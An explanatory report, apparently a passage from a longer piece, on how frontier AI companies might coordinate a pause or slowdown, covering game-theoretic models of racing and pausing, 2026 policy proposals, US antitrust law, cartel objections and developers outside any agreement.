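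Below 5%, the companies prefer to race rather than being trapped into it, because they count only their own lost profits. An agreement between them could not solve this problem, but a government that counted the public's losses could.

A pause can also come too late, since models already beyond the safe point remain dangerous during the pause. With λ at 6%, evenly matched companies would pause only if safety research could catch up within about 15 months. If it needed longer, they would prefer to keep racing and earn profits for as long as they could.

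### Why hidden progress makes a pause harder

Two companies can sustain a pause if each threatens to race should the other break it. This threat deters cheating only if the other company finds out soon enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* therefore assumes a delay between building an AI model and releasing it, during which the rival cannot see the model. A company that cheats can use that time to build a lead that its rival never closes.

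How long models can stay hidden before an agreement fails depends on how much the companies fear a disaster. In the example, with λ at 6%, the agreement would survive even if models stayed hidden for almost seven years. With λ at 5.1%, the companies barely prefer pacing to racing, and the agreement would fail if models stayed hidden for more than about seven months. An outside evaluator who could see unreleased models would shorten the time they stay hidden.

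*Racing to Ruin* assumes instead that a company that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes from developing stronger technology, not from using what already exists. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, both stop by the point where advancing while the other stood still would not be worth the danger. This is because a company that stops there knows the other will see it and stop too.

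If companies are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, each wants the other to stop first, because the one that continues gains ground until it finds out. Economists call this kind of waiting contest a war of attrition. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the news travels fairly quickly, the companies overshoot by an amount that shrinks roughly in line with the delay. If it travels too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes.

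Trust also matters, because a company may fear that its rival will never stop, whatever it sees. In one of the paper's examples, the danger is so severe that racing leads to disaster after one year on average. If news took two years on average to arrive, the companies would always race to disaster when each put the chance that its rival was reasonable below about 9%. Between 9% and 17%, they might stop at once or never stop. At 50%, two reasonable companies would race forever in at most about 4% of cases. They would need more trust if the danger were smaller, because stopping alone would then be worse for them compared with racing.

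Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can even do harm when trust is low. If two companies plan to stop on the same day, each has a reason to continue until it sees the other stop, because it would find out quickly. In the same example, with trust at about 8%, companies could stop together if news took more than 2.3 years to arrive, but not if it took between seven months and 2.3 years. If news took less than seven months, it would be worth stopping first.

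These results seem to contradict the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams take more risks when they know their rivals' capabilities. But each team in that model chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot see a rival's restraint and return it. In the pausing models, companies respond to what their rivals do, so information lets them reward restraint and punish cheating.

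An agreement to slow down depends on evidence that every company is respecting the limit, but the companies may not need to know exactly who is ahead. An evaluator could confirm that no company had started a forbidden training run while keeping secret how good each company's best model was.

### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wanted the means to slow down, such as ways to check that everyone was complying, not an immediate halt.

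Amodei's essay of 12 September proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to take the first step, which a company can take alone because it slows its work only slightly.

"Employee-like access" would let evaluators see AI systems before release, when cheating appears hardest to detect according to the pausing models. In May, METR had already published a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside companies. But an evaluator who reports only to the company she is evaluating cannot reassure its rivals. She would have to be free to tell them, or someone they trusted, if the company broke the agreement.

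Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had also begun to discuss a joint standards body before the essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said the companies had been working together for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The plan is modeled on the American body that regulates brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

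That comparison makes the plan look stronger than it is. A government agency supervises the brokers' regulator, and most brokers must join the regulator to do business with the public. The three AI companies intend to launch their body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Unless a law requires membership, a company that disliked a ruling could leave.

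On 30 November, Amodei suggested that Congress consider a 60-to-90-day wait before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic's own trial of such a wait lasts only 14 days. Amodei also suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with each company proving that its safeguards work before it crosses the next threshold.

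| Attempt | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Employees' statement | No new federal law |
| Outside evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI; Amodei wants Congress to consider requiring them |
| Joint standards body | Launch planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| White House accord | Companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December |
| Mandatory wait between models | Proposal |
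| Shared limits on capability | Proposal |

The auditor's deadline comes from Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement". The companies had delayed some of their own work but had not agreed on a common pace. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company did not intend to slow down much without one.

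### What competition law allows

American antitrust law makes a joint slowdown risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide customers or limit output, whatever their benefits. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, by the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead, argues that most exchanges of safety information would probably pass this test. Companies could share accident reports, safety methods and tests for dangerous behaviour. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Sharing prices, product plans or release dates would be much riskier, and access to a rival's unreleased model could accidentally reveal some of that information.

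Price fixing is illegal even when the motive is good. If two developers agreed not to undercut each other's prices so that both could afford more safety research, a court could still rule the agreement illegal.

Felstead also considers four ways to pause, which two other researchers, Alaga and Schuett, had proposed.

| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
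| Agreement | Companies sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails a test for dangerous abilities | High, because a court could see it as a limit on output |
| Shared auditor | Each company signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure anywhere | Uncertain; the companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | None under antitrust law |

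Anthropic's six-week delay was voluntary. If OpenAI had responded by waiting too, that would probably also have been legal, because copying a competitor is not in itself an agreement. The law therefore most readily allows pauses that rivals can abandon at any time.

Several changes could reduce the risk:

- **Joint research.** An existing law on joint research guarantees use of the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, when customers could normally claim three times as much. If an illegal pause cost them $1 billion, this would reduce their claim from $3 billion to $1 billion. But the law excludes limits on output, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses that someone can review.
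- **Shared warnings.** A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt exchanges of "information or assistance" that help prevent risks from frontier models. It follows a 2015 law on cybersecurity threats. Its wording doesn't clearly cover an agreement to stop training.
- **Official guidance.** The Justice Department and the FTC could replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Guidance is quicker than a new law, but it would not stop customers from suing.

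Current and former officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any developer with a concern. Their view is persuasive for sharing technical warnings, which the government approved for cybersecurity in 2014. But Mondaq points out that the 2014 policy doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development, their models' capabilities or their release dates, and a joint slowdown would involve all three.

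### Whether a slowdown would be a cartel

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition to make more money. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from challengers. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies could afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments, while businesses with many small custom models could not.

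A slowdown could also save the leaders a lot of money. Suppose three developers each earn 10 before research costs and spend 8 on research to keep up with one another. If they all agree to spend 4, each one's profit rises from 2 to 6 and none falls behind, while customers wait longer for better models. The companies would make this extra profit even if their models posed no danger.

The models of pausing cannot settle whether an agreement to slow down is a cartel. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that development has no direct cost, so it leaves out the savings that make critics suspicious. It does show that a worthwhile slowdown could also raise expected profits by reducing the risk of a disaster that would destroy them, so higher profits do not prove that an agreement is a cartel.

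Companies could agree to limit training and still compete on everything else, including prices, product improvements and sales of the models they already have. A limit that ended when models passed a published safety test would be harder to use as cover for a cartel than one the companies could extend as they liked. If a government set the limit, the companies would not be deciding how much competition to allow, although they would still lobby over it.

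Sacks's argument is strongest against audits that cost every company about the same, and much weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which small businesses cannot afford anyway. Exempting small models would answer much of his complaint, but Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and strip of their protections.

### Developers outside the agreement

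An agreement between American companies would not bind Chinese developers or all developers of open-weight models. If the closest outsider were six months behind and continued at full speed, it would catch up after six months of a complete pause, or after a year if the American companies slowed to half speed.

This limits how long a pause can last, but a shorter one can still be useful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, danger depends only on the most advanced company, so a leader can wait for safety research while its rival catches up. Outsiders might also progress more slowly during a pause, since some of them learn by copying the leaders' models.

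The objection is stronger if models behind the frontier are dangerous too. A pause in California would not remove a harmful open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Fudenberg and Koh point out that when a danger persists after everyone stops, companies have less future profit to protect and may be more willing to race. A developer that expected a careless outsider to cause a disaster anyway could reason the same way.

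A long slowdown would need China's cooperation. Hassabis has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Other proposals rely on threats to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centres, which could enforce a limit but might also start a conflict. An American company can admit outside evaluators whenever it chooses, but a pact would require the Chinese and American governments each to let the other's inspectors, or someone both trusted, check work that they regard as important to national security.
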